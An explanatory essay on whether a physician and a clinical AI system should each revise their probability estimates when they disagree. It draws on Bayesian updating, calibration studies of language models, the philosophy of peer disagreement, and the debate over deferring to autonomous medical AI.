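# When a physician and a clinical AI system disagree: should both revise their views?

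## What does it mean for a physician and an AI system to disagree, and for each to revise?

Physicians increasingly work with software that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, or recommends what to do about it. Some are classifiers, which turn a fixed list of inputs (age, heart rate, laboratory values) into a probability. Others are large language models, which generate text in response to text. A physician and either kind of system will sometimes reach different conclusions about the same patient, which raises the question of how far, if at all, each conclusion should move towards the other.

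For example, a patient might come to an emergency department short of breath. The physician suspects pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Before any examination, the probability is 20%, because 20% of similar patients have it. The physician examines the patient, finds little that points to a clot, and now puts the probability at 11%. The AI system, which uses the patient's records but has no access to the examination, gives a probability of 50%.

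(The 20% is a realistic figure. Roy, Friou and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score*, found embolism in 21.5% of suspected cases in one European group of emergency patients, and in 11% to 12% of the other three groups they studied.)

### Credence, for a person and for a machine

Philosophers call the probability that someone gives a claim a *credence*, so the physician's credence in embolism is 11%. For the AI system, the word means only the probability that the system reports or that its output implies. Nothing about beliefs follows. A nurse's hand and a thermometer can disagree about a fever, and nobody concludes that the thermometer holds opinions. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, treat the word "disagreement" in much the same way: they use it wherever the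 output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action, and add in a footnote that this does not make the system a full-fledged agent. (Whether a machine could count as an epistemic peer, someone as likely as oneself to be right on the question at hand, is a further matter.)

A classifier's credence is its output. A language model has at least two candidates: the percentage it writes when someone asks for one, and the probability it assigns to the words of an answer such as "Yes". Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested both on 660 hospital patients, using two openly available models and three diagnoses (sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure). On average, neither number ranked patients with a diagnosis above those without it any better than chance, and the word probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337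 for every patient. An ordinary classifier that the team trained on the same patients' data did better on every diagnosis. The two language models are old by the standards of 2026, so these results don't show how well current systems perform. But with any language model, someone still has to check that the probability of the next words tracks the probability of disease.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measures the probability that a model puts on each diagnosis separately from its propensity to submit a diagnosis at that point. A model can favour a diagnosis without submitting it, much as a physician may lean towards embolism without being ready to write it down. Verbal answers are harder to interpret than a figure such as 50%, which gives the physician something definite to disagree with. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models put words such as "unlikely"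 in much the same order as people do, but without the human calibration.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A *prior* is a credence before some particular piece of evidence comes in. Physicians call it the pre-test probability, and the review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* describes two ways of arriving at it: clinical judgement alone, which is subjective, or a scoring system. Bayes' rule then gives the credence that should follow the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

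$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a finding is if the disease is present than if it is absent. For a test with two possible results, *Bayes at the Bedside* writes out one ratio for each:

$$LR^+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \qquad LR^- = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

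Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. If these are 80% and 60%, then 80 of 100 people with the disease test positive, as do 40 of 100 people without it. A positive result is therefore twice as probable in people with the disease, a ratio of 2. A negative result occurs in 20 of the people with the disease and 60 of those without it, a ratio of 1/3. If the prior probability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a positive result raises the odds to 2 to 1 (67%) and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 3 (25%).

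In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) took these figures from a common urine dipstick test for infection. They gave a hypothetical AI tool the same accuracy and asked 372 Danish primary care physicians for a probability before and after the result. The difference between the two probabilities is a *revision* (or update), a change of credence in response to new information, which may include the other party's opinion.

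Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring revisions. From a prior of 20%, a positive test result might raise the probability to 33%, and a negative result on the same test might lower it to 8%. The negative result is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by three, while the positive one only doubles them, but the two changes are almost the same size in percentage points (12 and 13).

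The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate the likelihood ratio of the evidence from the prior and the revised probability. In the embolism case, the prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The physician's 11% is odds of about 1 to 8, so the examination had a likelihood ratio of about 1/2, meaning that such findings are half as probable in patients with a clot as in patients without one. The system's 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so the records had a likelihood ratio of 4. The two probabilities hardly contradict each other, because the physician's is based on the examination and the system's on the records. How to combine them is a separate problem, with several rival rules.

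Different priors alone can produce a disagreement. If the system had started from 11.7%, the rate in another of the groups that Roy and colleagues studied, the same records, with the same ratio of 4, would have led to about 35% instead of 50%. Part of any gap between a physician and a system may therefore come from the hospital where the system was trained rather than from the patient.

### Calibration, and why both can be right

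The patient either has a clot or doesn't, so no single outcome can show that 11% was the wrong number. But we can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, over many cases. About 30% of the patients given a 30% probability should have the disease. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, stresses that calibration is independent of discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. A model can rank every patient correctly and still give probabilities that are uniformly too high. A model can also be calibrated without discriminating at all. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that always states the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right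 answers from wrong ones. The same would be true of a system that output 20% for every patient with suspected embolism, if 20% of them had one.

The physician and the system can therefore both be perfectly calibrated and still disagree. Perhaps 11% of patients with these examination findings have a clot, and 50% of patients with these records do. Both can be true because they describe different groups of patients, and this patient belongs to both. The difference is not, on its own, evidence that either the physician or the system has made a mistake.

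Perfect calibration is a generous assumption. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for the best model to nearly 13 for the worst, and from 4 to 14 across specialties. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. These figures don't transfer directly to the 50%, because confidence in an exam answer differs from the probability that a patient has a clot, and newer models have since replaced the six. But the study is a reason to ask for a system's calibration record on relevant kinds of patients before giving its output much weight.

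### Private and shared evidence

*Private evidence* is information that only one of the two parties has. *Shared evidence* is information that both have already used. In the embolism case, the physician's private evidence is what the examination showed about the patient's calf, breathing and general appearance. The system's private evidence is the pattern in the records. The 20% starting point is shared evidence.

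"Has" is slightly imprecise here, since the physician is free to open the records. Huang and colleagues point out that records contain much that is relevant to a urinary infection, such as earlier infections, recent procedures and catheters, but that physicians may find this information difficult or slow to process during a consultation. Current symptoms, by contrast, are readily available to the physician. Huang and colleagues contrast this case with radiology, where the physician and the software evaluate the same image. Two readers of one scan have little private evidence, so when they differ it is mostly because they weigh the same evidence differently or started from different priors.

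Once the physician types the examination findings into the record, a system that runs on the record has them too. Sometimes the system's inputs also include the physician's opinion. Roy and colleagues' embolism score, 4PEPS, adds up thirteen items, and the one with the most weight, at 5 points, is the physician's own judgement that embolism is the most likely diagnosis. A physician who ticks that box, sees a high score and grows more confident is partly responding to their own opinion. This is *double counting*, treating the same information as new evidence more than once.

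Huang and colleagues built the distinction into a later stage of their experiment, in which every physician saw both a dipstick result and an AI prediction. They told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and told others that it had not. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should revise their estimate less if the AI has already used the result, because the dipstick then adds little or nothing to the prediction.

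### Disagreement about treatment

Disagreements about what to do are more complicated than the factual disagreements discussed so far, and they can persist even when both parties fully agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old whose scan shows a small embolism and who also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners), while the physician, Dr. Parker, agrees that there is a clot but prefers no drug and close monitoring.

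Pozzi and colleagues distinguish several sources of disagreement. The physician and the system may have different evidence. Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, but the system has neither piece of information. They may also weigh the evidence differently, such as how much an old bleed should count. Or the disagreement may be about values. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against a clot and the other against a bleed. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how probable each harm is, but not which one this patient would rather risk. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) report the concern that systems which recommend treatments rank the options without regard to the patient's values.

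Some evidence suggests that disagreement about diagnoses and disagreement about orders (tests, drugs, referrals) do not always occur together. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians reviewed 799 patient encounters without knowing whether the decisions came from a model or from the actual care. They objected to the models' diagnoses about as often as to the real ones. For orders, the median number of objections per encounter was zero for the actual care, one for one model and two for the other.

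The physician and the system can also hold different credences but choose the same action. Roy and colleagues considered it safe to stop looking for an embolism when its probability is below 2%. Both 11% and 50% are well above that, so both call for another test, normally D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot. A level below 1.0 micrograms per millilitre has a likelihood ratio of 0.08, which lowers the physician's 11% to about 1% and the system's 50% to about 7%. The patient can then go home on the physician's estimate, but needs a scan or a stricter cutoff on the system's. Under the 4PEPS rules, for a patient of 50 or younger, a level below 0.5 would rule out embolism on either estimate and a level of 1.0 or more would mean a scan on either, so the disagreement changes this patient's care only if the level falls in between.

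### Three things that "the AI revised" can mean

A physician revises a view by learning something and changing their mind. For an AI system, "revising" can refer to three quite different events, some of which physicians can observe better than others.

The simplest kind of revision is a rerun, in which somebody changes the inputs of a fixed classifier and runs it again. 4PEPS, for example, adds 3 points if the patient's oxygen saturation drops below 95%, so a patient who had 4 points would then have 7 and move from the low-risk band to the moderate one. As long as the interface displays its inputs, the physician can see what changed and what the output was before and after. But the physician cannot argue with a classifier that has no input for the physician's opinion, so it will return 50% however firmly the physician says 11%.

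A language model can change its answer within a conversation even though its parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. Its input is the whole conversation so far, which includes the physician's objection as well as any new finding. When the answer changes, the physician does not see whether the new finding or merely the objection caused it. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different figures without any new information.

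*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) proposes grading this kind of revision on a scale from 1 to 5. A model gets a 1 if important new evidence leaves its list of diagnoses unchanged or moves it in the wrong direction, and a 2 if it substantially overreacts or underreacts. To update appropriately, the model must also avoid counting related findings twice. The rubric applies only when a change in diagnostic belief can be observed, typically because information arrives in stages, so a single snapshot of a patient gets no mark. Similarly, a physician who asks the system only once gets an estimate but has no revision to judge.

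Even a visible series of estimates needs interpretation. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model and intensive care specialists estimated the same risk in each phase after a brain haemorrhage. The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists did, and its rate of false reassurance fell in later phases. Its advantage over the specialists came from a more cautious threshold, which led it to call few patients low-risk, and not from distinguishing better between higher-risk and lower-risk patients.

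The remaining event is retraining, in which engineers fit the system again on many more cases and so change its parameters. Established risk scores already go through something like this. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that the STS models, a family of risk scores for heart surgery, are periodically re-estimated, and that the work to recalibrate a rival score was a response to drift. The embolism patient's outcome might eventually be one of thousands of rows in a retraining dataset. The physician doesn't see the retraining, but may notice that the same inputs give a different number than they did months earlier, or may receive a notice from the manufacturer.

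Retraining still matters because, as *When the Algorithm Speaks First* notes, a deployed model errs "by whole classes of patients at a stroke". If the 50% reflects such a fault, rerunning the model with better inputs or arguing with a language model may correct the error for this patient. But neither changes the model's parameters, so the same fault will affect the next similar patient.

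## Does the duty to give ground to an equal hold between a physician and a machine?

In the embolism case, the physician's 11% and the AI system's 50% come from different evidence, which partly explains the gap. Disagreement is harder to explain when both sides have the same evidence. Suppose the patient now has a CT scan, and a radiologist and an AI system both read it. The radiologist estimates a 20% probability of a clot, and the system's estimate is 80%. In the past the two have been right about equally often. Should the radiologist move towards 80% merely because the system's estimate differs from their own?

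Philosophers have debated this question for about twenty years, usually about two people rather than a radiologist and an AI system. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, divides the answers into two camps. *Steadfast* views generally allow people to keep their credence when someone disagrees. *Conciliatory* views require them to revise it, often substantially.

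The standard example in favour of conciliation is a restaurant bill. Two friends each work out an equal share in their heads. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, a calculator showed each of them to be right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliation accept that the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and think $45 about as likely.

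### The equal weight view

The best-known conciliatory position is the *equal weight view*, which the philosopher Adam Elga defended in 2007. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, breaks it into four claims. The two people must be epistemic peers. Neither may dismiss the other by relying on the reasoning in dispute. Each must give both opinions equal weight. Doing so must change what they believe about the question itself, not only their opinion of their own reliability. Many of the objections concern the last claim. Some philosophers think a person can admit that their reasoning is suspect and still be right to believe whatever the evidence supports.

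Elga asks what would happen if people favoured themselves. Imagine that the radiologist and the system disagree about 100 scans, and that nobody finds out which was right. If the radiologist is 70% confident of being right each time, they should expect to have been right on about 70 scans and the system on about 30. The radiologist could then conclude that they are the better reader without having checked a single case. Elga considers this absurd. The philosopher David Enoch accepts something close to it, because he thinks that everyone has to start from their own beliefs. On his view, a disagreement should lower my confidence in the claim and in both of us, but more sharply in my opponent than in myself. Justin replies that this counts the disagreement twice. If I have already explained it by my opponent's mistake, it gives me little reason to doubt myself.

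A radiologist who always knew that the system could disagree still learns something new when it does. Justin gives the example of two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same texts. They agree and are right 80% of the time, and agree and are wrong 10% of the time. In the remaining 10% they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. Before they compare counts, each has an 85% chance of being right. (Justin says 80%, but this leaves out the 5% of cases in which that editor is right and the other is wrong.) Once they find that they disagree, the chance falls to 50%, because they have learned that this text is one of the difficult ones. They could not have learned this from knowing only that they might disagree.

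Giving a peer's view equal weight can mean becoming more confident than either person was, rather than meeting halfway. Christensen describes someone who reaches a credence of 0.92, after allowing for their own possible mistakes, and then learns that a peer has independently reached 0.91. Although slightly lower, the peer's figure suggests that the reasoning was sound, which is a reason to go above 0.92, though how far above is a separate question.

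### Kelly's objection

Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that the equal weight view neglects the evidence that people started from. In his example, as Christensen retells it, two peers, Right and Wrong, consider the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. Right arrives at 0.2, but Wrong makes a mistake and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 when they compare notes. Right's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and Wrong's fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each revises by a factor of four. Kelly finds it implausible that reason should require equal revisions from someone who read the evidence properly and someone who didn't. He complains that the original evidence "gets completely swamped by purely psychological facts" about what the two people believe.

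In a companion case, the evidence still supports a credence of 0.2, but one peer has a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. They split the difference at 0.8, and the equal weight view seems to imply that this is reasonable. A radiologist and an AI system that both mistook the same blur for a clot would be in this position, and their compromise would be no better than their original readings.

Kelly's alternative is to consider the total evidence, meaning the original evidence plus the facts about who believes what. In the first example, the opinions of Right and Wrong roughly cancel out, but the original evidence still favours 0.2. So Right should move, but end up below 0.5.

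Christensen agrees that Right and Wrong aren't equally rational after they compromise, but he denies that the equal weight view implies they are. The view covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees. Wrong can respond to that fact perfectly and still have an earlier mistake to correct. The same is true of both people in the companion case.

This leaves a puzzle, which Christensen credits to Kelly. Right and Wrong now have the same evidence and the same credence, so how can one be more rational than the other? Christensen answers that the force of some evidence depends on whom it is about. If I may have taken a pill that impairs algebraic reasoning, I should trust my algebra less, but nobody else has reason to trust theirs less. Similarly, I can check my reasoning against a peer's conclusion but not against my own. For Right, the relevant evidence is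 therefore the original evidence plus one dissenting opinion, which leads to 0.5. A third person who reads the evidence correctly and hears both opinions has one that agrees with their reading and one that disagrees, so they should end up below 0.5, as Kelly thought Right should.

In the hospital, the third person could be a senior colleague who reads the scan, sees that it supports 20%, and then hears both figures. According to Christensen, this colleague should stay below 50%, while the radiologist, who read the scan just as well, should go to 50%. This result is less odd than it looks, because another reader has confirmed the colleague's reading and so far nobody has confirmed the radiologist's.

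Unlike the narrator of Kelly's example, the radiologist does not know what the evidence supports, and being Wrong feels much the same as being Right. If the rule is that only Wrong should make the larger revision, Wrong will not think it applies to them. Christensen's position therefore seems better as advice to follow at the time. But it has a real drawback, which Kelly identified. Some radiologists who read the scan correctly will move towards a system that read it badly, and no rule they could apply on the spot would prevent this.

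### What the physician may not say

Christensen thinks the two camps are divided only over whether I may use my own reasoning about the disputed matter when I judge how far to trust an opponent's opinion. He holds that I may not, and calls this the *independence principle*.

The principle rules out this argument by the radiologist: "There is no clot on this scan. The system's output implies that there probably is one. So the system is wrong this time, and I can ignore it." The radiologist may be correct, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss any disagreement, even with large numbers of experts.

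A good test is whether the radiologist could have given the reason before looking at the scan. They may point out that the system performs badly on images from this model of scanner, or that it did not have the patient's earlier scans. They may also cite their own method, such as always reading each scan twice. The principle also requires them to consider facts that count against them, such as being twenty hours into a shift.

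Some disagreements are so extreme that revising one's view at all seems wrong. In another of Christensen's examples, one of the two friends works out the bill on paper, repeats it on a calculator, checks it in several ways, and gets $43 every time. The other friend appears to have been just as careful and announces $45. Many people think the first friend needn't revise their view much, and Christensen argues that this apparent counterexample to the independence principle is compatible with it. Two careful and clear-headed people almost never end up in this position, so something strange has probably happened, perhaps that one of them is joking, lying or drunk. The first friend can rule out most of these possibilities for themselves but not for the other person, and can do so without relying on the answer being $43.

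The unusual explanations for a disagreement are different when one side is a machine. Suppose a system gives a 95% probability of appendicitis for a patient whose appendix was removed ten years ago. The physician can suspect that the system received another patient's data, because a properly working system would hardly ever produce such a figure. The physician can check which patient is in the room, but may not be able to see what data the system received. But an ordinary misreading by either side can explain a disagreement over a faint shadow on a scan.

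Justin proposes a narrower version of the independence principle, which excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. In his example, one of two colleagues who are peers in common historical knowledge announces that the Black Death never happened. The other has recently read a detailed article about it, and may use the article to discount the colleague's opinion because the article goes beyond common knowledge. In the same way, a radiologist who is the system's peer at reading CT scans could discount its opinion on the basis of an ultrasound of the patient's leg, but not on the basis of their own reading of the CT scan. Justin admits that the boundary is unclear. In medicine, for instance, a comparison with last year's scan could count as separate evidence or as part of reading this one.

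### Does conciliation undermine itself?

Many philosophers reject conciliation, and presumably some of them are peers of those who accept it. The view therefore seems to require its own supporters to give it up. Knoks (2021), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, describes someone who believes in both free will and conciliation. One friend denies free will, and another denies that people should conciliate. If this person applies conciliation to free will, they must stop believing in free will. But if they first apply conciliation to itself, they must abandon it, and the disagreement about free will no longer gives them a reason to change their mind. The view therefore appears to give contradictory advice about whether to keep believing in free will.

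Defenders of conciliation have replied in several ways. Elga proposes that belief in conciliation should itself be exempt from conciliation. Christensen accepts that cases like this one force people to violate some ideal of rationality, but denies that this makes the view false. Knoks builds a formal model of the reasoning and argues that the advice is consistent.

Justin replies to a recent version of the objection by Jonathan Dixon, who assumes that peers who disagree must suspend judgement. Justin points out that a view about credences doesn't have this consequence. Suppose eight of ten peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliation and the other two have a credence of 0.1. If all ten move to the average, 0.66, they can still think conciliation is more likely true than false.

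This works only if most of the peers favour conciliation to begin with. Justin reports that the view has received largely negative attention, so a poll of philosophers might well find that fewer than half support it. His defence shows that conciliation doesn't necessarily defeat itself, but not that it survives. He also leaves open whether evidence about a person's reliability should change that person's beliefs about the question at hand. He claims that if it should, conciliation probably follows.

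The objection arises when the disagreement is about conciliation itself, so a radiologist who disagrees with the system about a clot can set most of it aside.

### Is the AI system a peer?

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, applied the idea of peer disagreement to clinicians and algorithms. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, quotes their central questions: How much weight should a clinician give to an algorithm's conflicting diagnosis? Should they wake their superior for another opinion, or would the superior be annoyed because the algorithm had already given a clear answer? Grote and Berens concluded that the clinician can do very little "on epistemic grounds" to resolve the disagreement.

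Whether a physician and a machine are peers depends partly on the definition. Kelly's definition includes access to the evidence, intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. A classifier probably can't be thoughtful, and a system that uses only the patient's records lacks some of the physician's evidence. Elga's requires only that the two be equally likely to be right. Justin adds that peers in this sense can have different evidence as long as they are equally accurate on balance, so having different inputs doesn't disqualify a machine.

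It is harder to show that the two are equally accurate. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) observes that one can compare a physician and a system across the whole population, in one community, in a protected group or among patients with a particular disease. These comparisons may give different results, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one. Hatherley also thinks that claims of machine superiority have usually proved exaggerated or misleading. That judgement may become outdated as systems improve, but choosing a comparison will still be a problem.

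Grote and Keeling give an example with invented figures, in which a clinician and an algorithm both judge pain from knee X-rays. The clinician judges 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients correctly, and the algorithm's figures are the reverse. If there are equal numbers of each, both are right 80% of the time and look like perfect peers. But if the judgement is a simple yes or no and their errors are unrelated, the algorithm is right in about four out of five disagreements about Black patients (27 for every 7 in which the clinician is right). The clinician has the same advantage for white patients. They are therefore peers on average, but not for any patient whose group the clinician knows. The independence principle allows the clinician to take this difference in accuracy into account, because the clinician could know about it before seeing the X-ray.

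Even if someone establishes that a system is a physician's peer, retraining may change that. Hatherley adds that two copies of one system can diverge if different hospitals update them on local data. A track record applies only to a particular version, and an update that improves the system overall may still make it worse for some patients.

These are good reasons to doubt that a given system is exactly the physician's equal, but not to ignore it. A system that is right somewhat less often than the physician still provides some evidence, and one that is right more often provides more. The duty to give ground to an equal is best understood as a special case of a more general duty to give any source the weight that its reliability on similar cases justifies.

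Grote later became more critical of the peer comparison. He and Keeling call it somewhat unattractive, because clinicians tend to rely too much on algorithmic advice and because of the concern about patients' values. They would rather give the clinician and the algorithm the tasks each does best. Their objections concern what happens when hospitals use a system as a competing adviser, and don't show that its output is poor evidence.

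### The reconciliation problem

If the second reader of the scan were a colleague, the radiologist could ask why they said 80%. The colleague might point to a dark patch in one branch of the artery. The radiologist would look again and might see the clot, or might explain the patch as a blur caused by breathing. Many disagreements end this way, without either reader having to give weight to an unexplained opinion.

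When a system is opaque, people cannot understand the reasoning behind its output, so it is unclear how they should change their confidence in their own judgement. Hatherley, drawing on work by Maya Krishnan, calls this the *reconciliation problem*. Funer describes a stalemate in which the physician can give reasons, but only the system's accuracy supports its output.

The philosopher Alex London objects that much of medicine is already opaque. Physicians prescribed aspirin for years without knowing much about how it worked, and they often cannot explain their own judgements. Funer replies that one can at least question a physician and check whether the answers are plausible. Explanations that engineers add to an opaque system don't fully replace this questioning. Hatherley notes that they only approximate how the system reached its output, and that researchers have obtained reassuring explanations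 even from untrained models. A language model will answer "Why 80%?" fluently, but similar caution seems sensible because a plausible answer may not describe how the model produced the figure.

A system's opacity does not seem to remove the physician's reason to revise their view. In the restaurant, the friend says "$45" without giving reasons, and that is enough to make $43 doubtful. A radiologist who cannot ask the system for its reasons loses one way to find out which reading is wrong, but the disagreement is still evidence that one of them is. The system's track record then matters more, because the radiologist has little else to judge the system by.

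Funer also worries about responsibility, because a physician who adopts a recommendation they cannot explain cannot justify it to the patient either. This is a strong objection to adopting an opaque treatment recommendation wholesale, but a weaker one to changing a credence. The radiologist can move from 20% to 50% and truthfully tell the patient that two readings of the scan conflict and that another test would help.

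### Is the duty symmetrical?

Whether a physician can have a duty to give ground to a machine depends on where the duty comes from. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argued in 2013 that it comes from the relationship between the two people who disagree. Peers who deliberate together are accountable to each other, so each can make demands on what the other believes, much as you can demand that someone get off your foot. If this were the whole explanation, a physician would have no duty to give ground to a machine, because a machine cannot hold a physician to account.

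In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap reject Peter's explanation by comparing two cases. In the first, two equally good logicians, Gargi and Maitreyi, disagree about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Gargi's credence is 0.9 and Maitreyi's is 0.1, and Gargi should move to 0.5. In the second, Gargi is alone and has a credence of 0.9, but learns that she has swallowed a drug that makes her right only half the time. She should again move to 0.5, although nobody is making any claim on her. They also argue that people should conciliate with a peer who is dead or out of reach and never knew of the disagreement. They conclude that disagreement matters as evidence that one's own reasoning may have failed, and that responding to it is part of each thinker's responsibility for their own beliefs.

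If they are right, the physician's duty doesn't depend on the machine having duties or standing to make demands. Like the drug or the dead colleague's opinion, the system's 80% gives the radiologist a reason to suspect a mistake.

Disagreement can also be evidence in a more direct way, by supporting the other party's answer. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine a mathematics problem with four possible answers: 23, 25, 28 and 29. If I choose 28 and my peer chooses 25, I should become less confident in 28 and think 25 more likely than 23 or 29. Likewise, if a physician suspects embolism and a reliable system gives pneumonia as the most probable diagnosis, the physician has a reason to doubt embolism and to consider pneumonia in particular.

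The philosopher Boisseau criticised the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Whether a system is called an instrument or an expert makes little difference to how one should revise a credence. Chaturvedi and Kashyap, following Christensen, already compare the opinions of human peers to thermometer readings, which matter because they are reliable. The label matters more for *preemption* (letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons) and for deciding who must answer for a mistake.

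It makes little sense to say that the machine has a duty, but the evidence is still symmetrical. If the system's reading is a reason for the radiologist to raise their estimate above 20%, the radiologist's reading is equally a reason for the final estimate to be below 80%. The people who design and install the system decide whether its output can take the radiologist's reading into account. If it can't, the radiologist has to combine the two figures alone.

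## Should the physician defer, overrule, weigh the output or ask a colleague?

The literature on clinical AI offers four policies for a physician who disagrees with a system: adopting its verdict, weighing it together with their own reasons, setting it aside, and asking another physician.

A small model makes these easier to compare. Imagine 100 patients and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a clot. The physician is right about 80 patients and the system about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the results look like this:

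| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 72 | 8 |
| Physician wrong | 18 | 2 |

They disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those.

### The case for deference

A physician who always adopts the system's answer will diagnose 90 patients correctly, while one who adopts it in a random half of the disagreements will diagnose 85 correctly. Here, sticking to one's own opinion some of the time means five fewer correct diagnoses, even though it may feel like a sensible compromise.

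*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces the *track-record argument* to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if an authority reliably does better than you, you are most likely to be right when you let its verdict replace your own reasons, which is called *preemption*. Mixing the two would only lower your accuracy. In the embolism case, the physician would drop the 11% estimate, adopt the system's 50%, and no longer count the examination as evidence against a clot.

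Bjerring and Busch applied a similar idea to medicine in 2021. As Pozzi and colleagues report, they argued that a practitioner is epistemically obliged to align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They didn't welcome this conclusion, because they thought it would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also allowed that a clinician's know-how might sometimes excuse departing from the system's advice, though the clinician would have to justify doing so. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats a trained clinical eye as a lesser kind of evidence from the start.

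The track-record argument shows only that the physician shouldn't overrule the system at random, and physicians don't pick cases at random. Suppose the physician overrules the system in ten of the 26 disagreements and is right in six of them. The number of correct diagnoses rises from 90 to 92, because six patients gain a correct diagnosis and four lose one. So a less accurate physician can still improve on the system if they can recognise the cases in which they are more likely to be right. Feeling sure is probably a poor way to identify those cases, and it is better to rely on knowing that the system never had the examination findings.

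Lange also objects that an authority may not have considered everything that a less expert person knows, and that a system's excellent record can tempt people to assume that the system has. The emergency physician, for example, might suppose that the 50% already reflects the examination, when it doesn't.

A machine's mistakes may also be harder to notice. A human expert facing a question beyond their expertise may hesitate or contradict themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs. This is truer of an image classifier than of a language model, which can give hedged or contradictory answers, although its hedging may not correspond to its accuracy.

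The last objection is that an opaque system gives the physician a conclusion without reasons to replace the ones they discarded. If a new laboratory result arrives an hour later, they may not know whether that conclusion already accounted for something like it.

### Should there be a physician in the loop at all?

Some people would go further and take certain decisions away from physicians. In August 2026, *JAMA* published an article arguing that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI. Medical Economics lists its authors as the oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. The medical reference service epocrates quotes them as calling their conclusion "unsettling". According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, they reviewed studies published since January 2024 and considered five tasks: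 taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They think autonomous systems could be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports their central claim that when AI alone is better at a task than humans alone, combining them does worse than AI alone. Emanuel thinks doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule the AI. The claim depends on these mistakes. In the model, a physician who always deferred would match the system's score of 90, so the physician lowers the score only by overruling the system and being wrong more often than right.

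(Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not a reason to reject it.)

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied that many of the studies *JAMA*'s authors relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that not all of them supported the claim. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of physicians and language models use simulated cases and structured narratives, which don't establish that a system is safe or effective in real care. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but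 compares these tasks to licensing examinations.

Written cases also remove the physician's private evidence. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and typed them up, so the physician and the system read the same text. Private evidence is the best reason a less accurate physician has for not deferring completely. A study that removes it can show who reasons better from a given set of facts, but not whether a physician who has felt the patient's calf should ignore what they felt.

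TecnoAndroid reports that Emanuel replied to critics that ChatGPT came out less than four years ago and the forecast concerns the next four. Robert Wachter, a physician who criticised the article, concedes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem. If AI systems also start collecting more of the evidence themselves, physicians will have less private evidence and stronger reason to defer.

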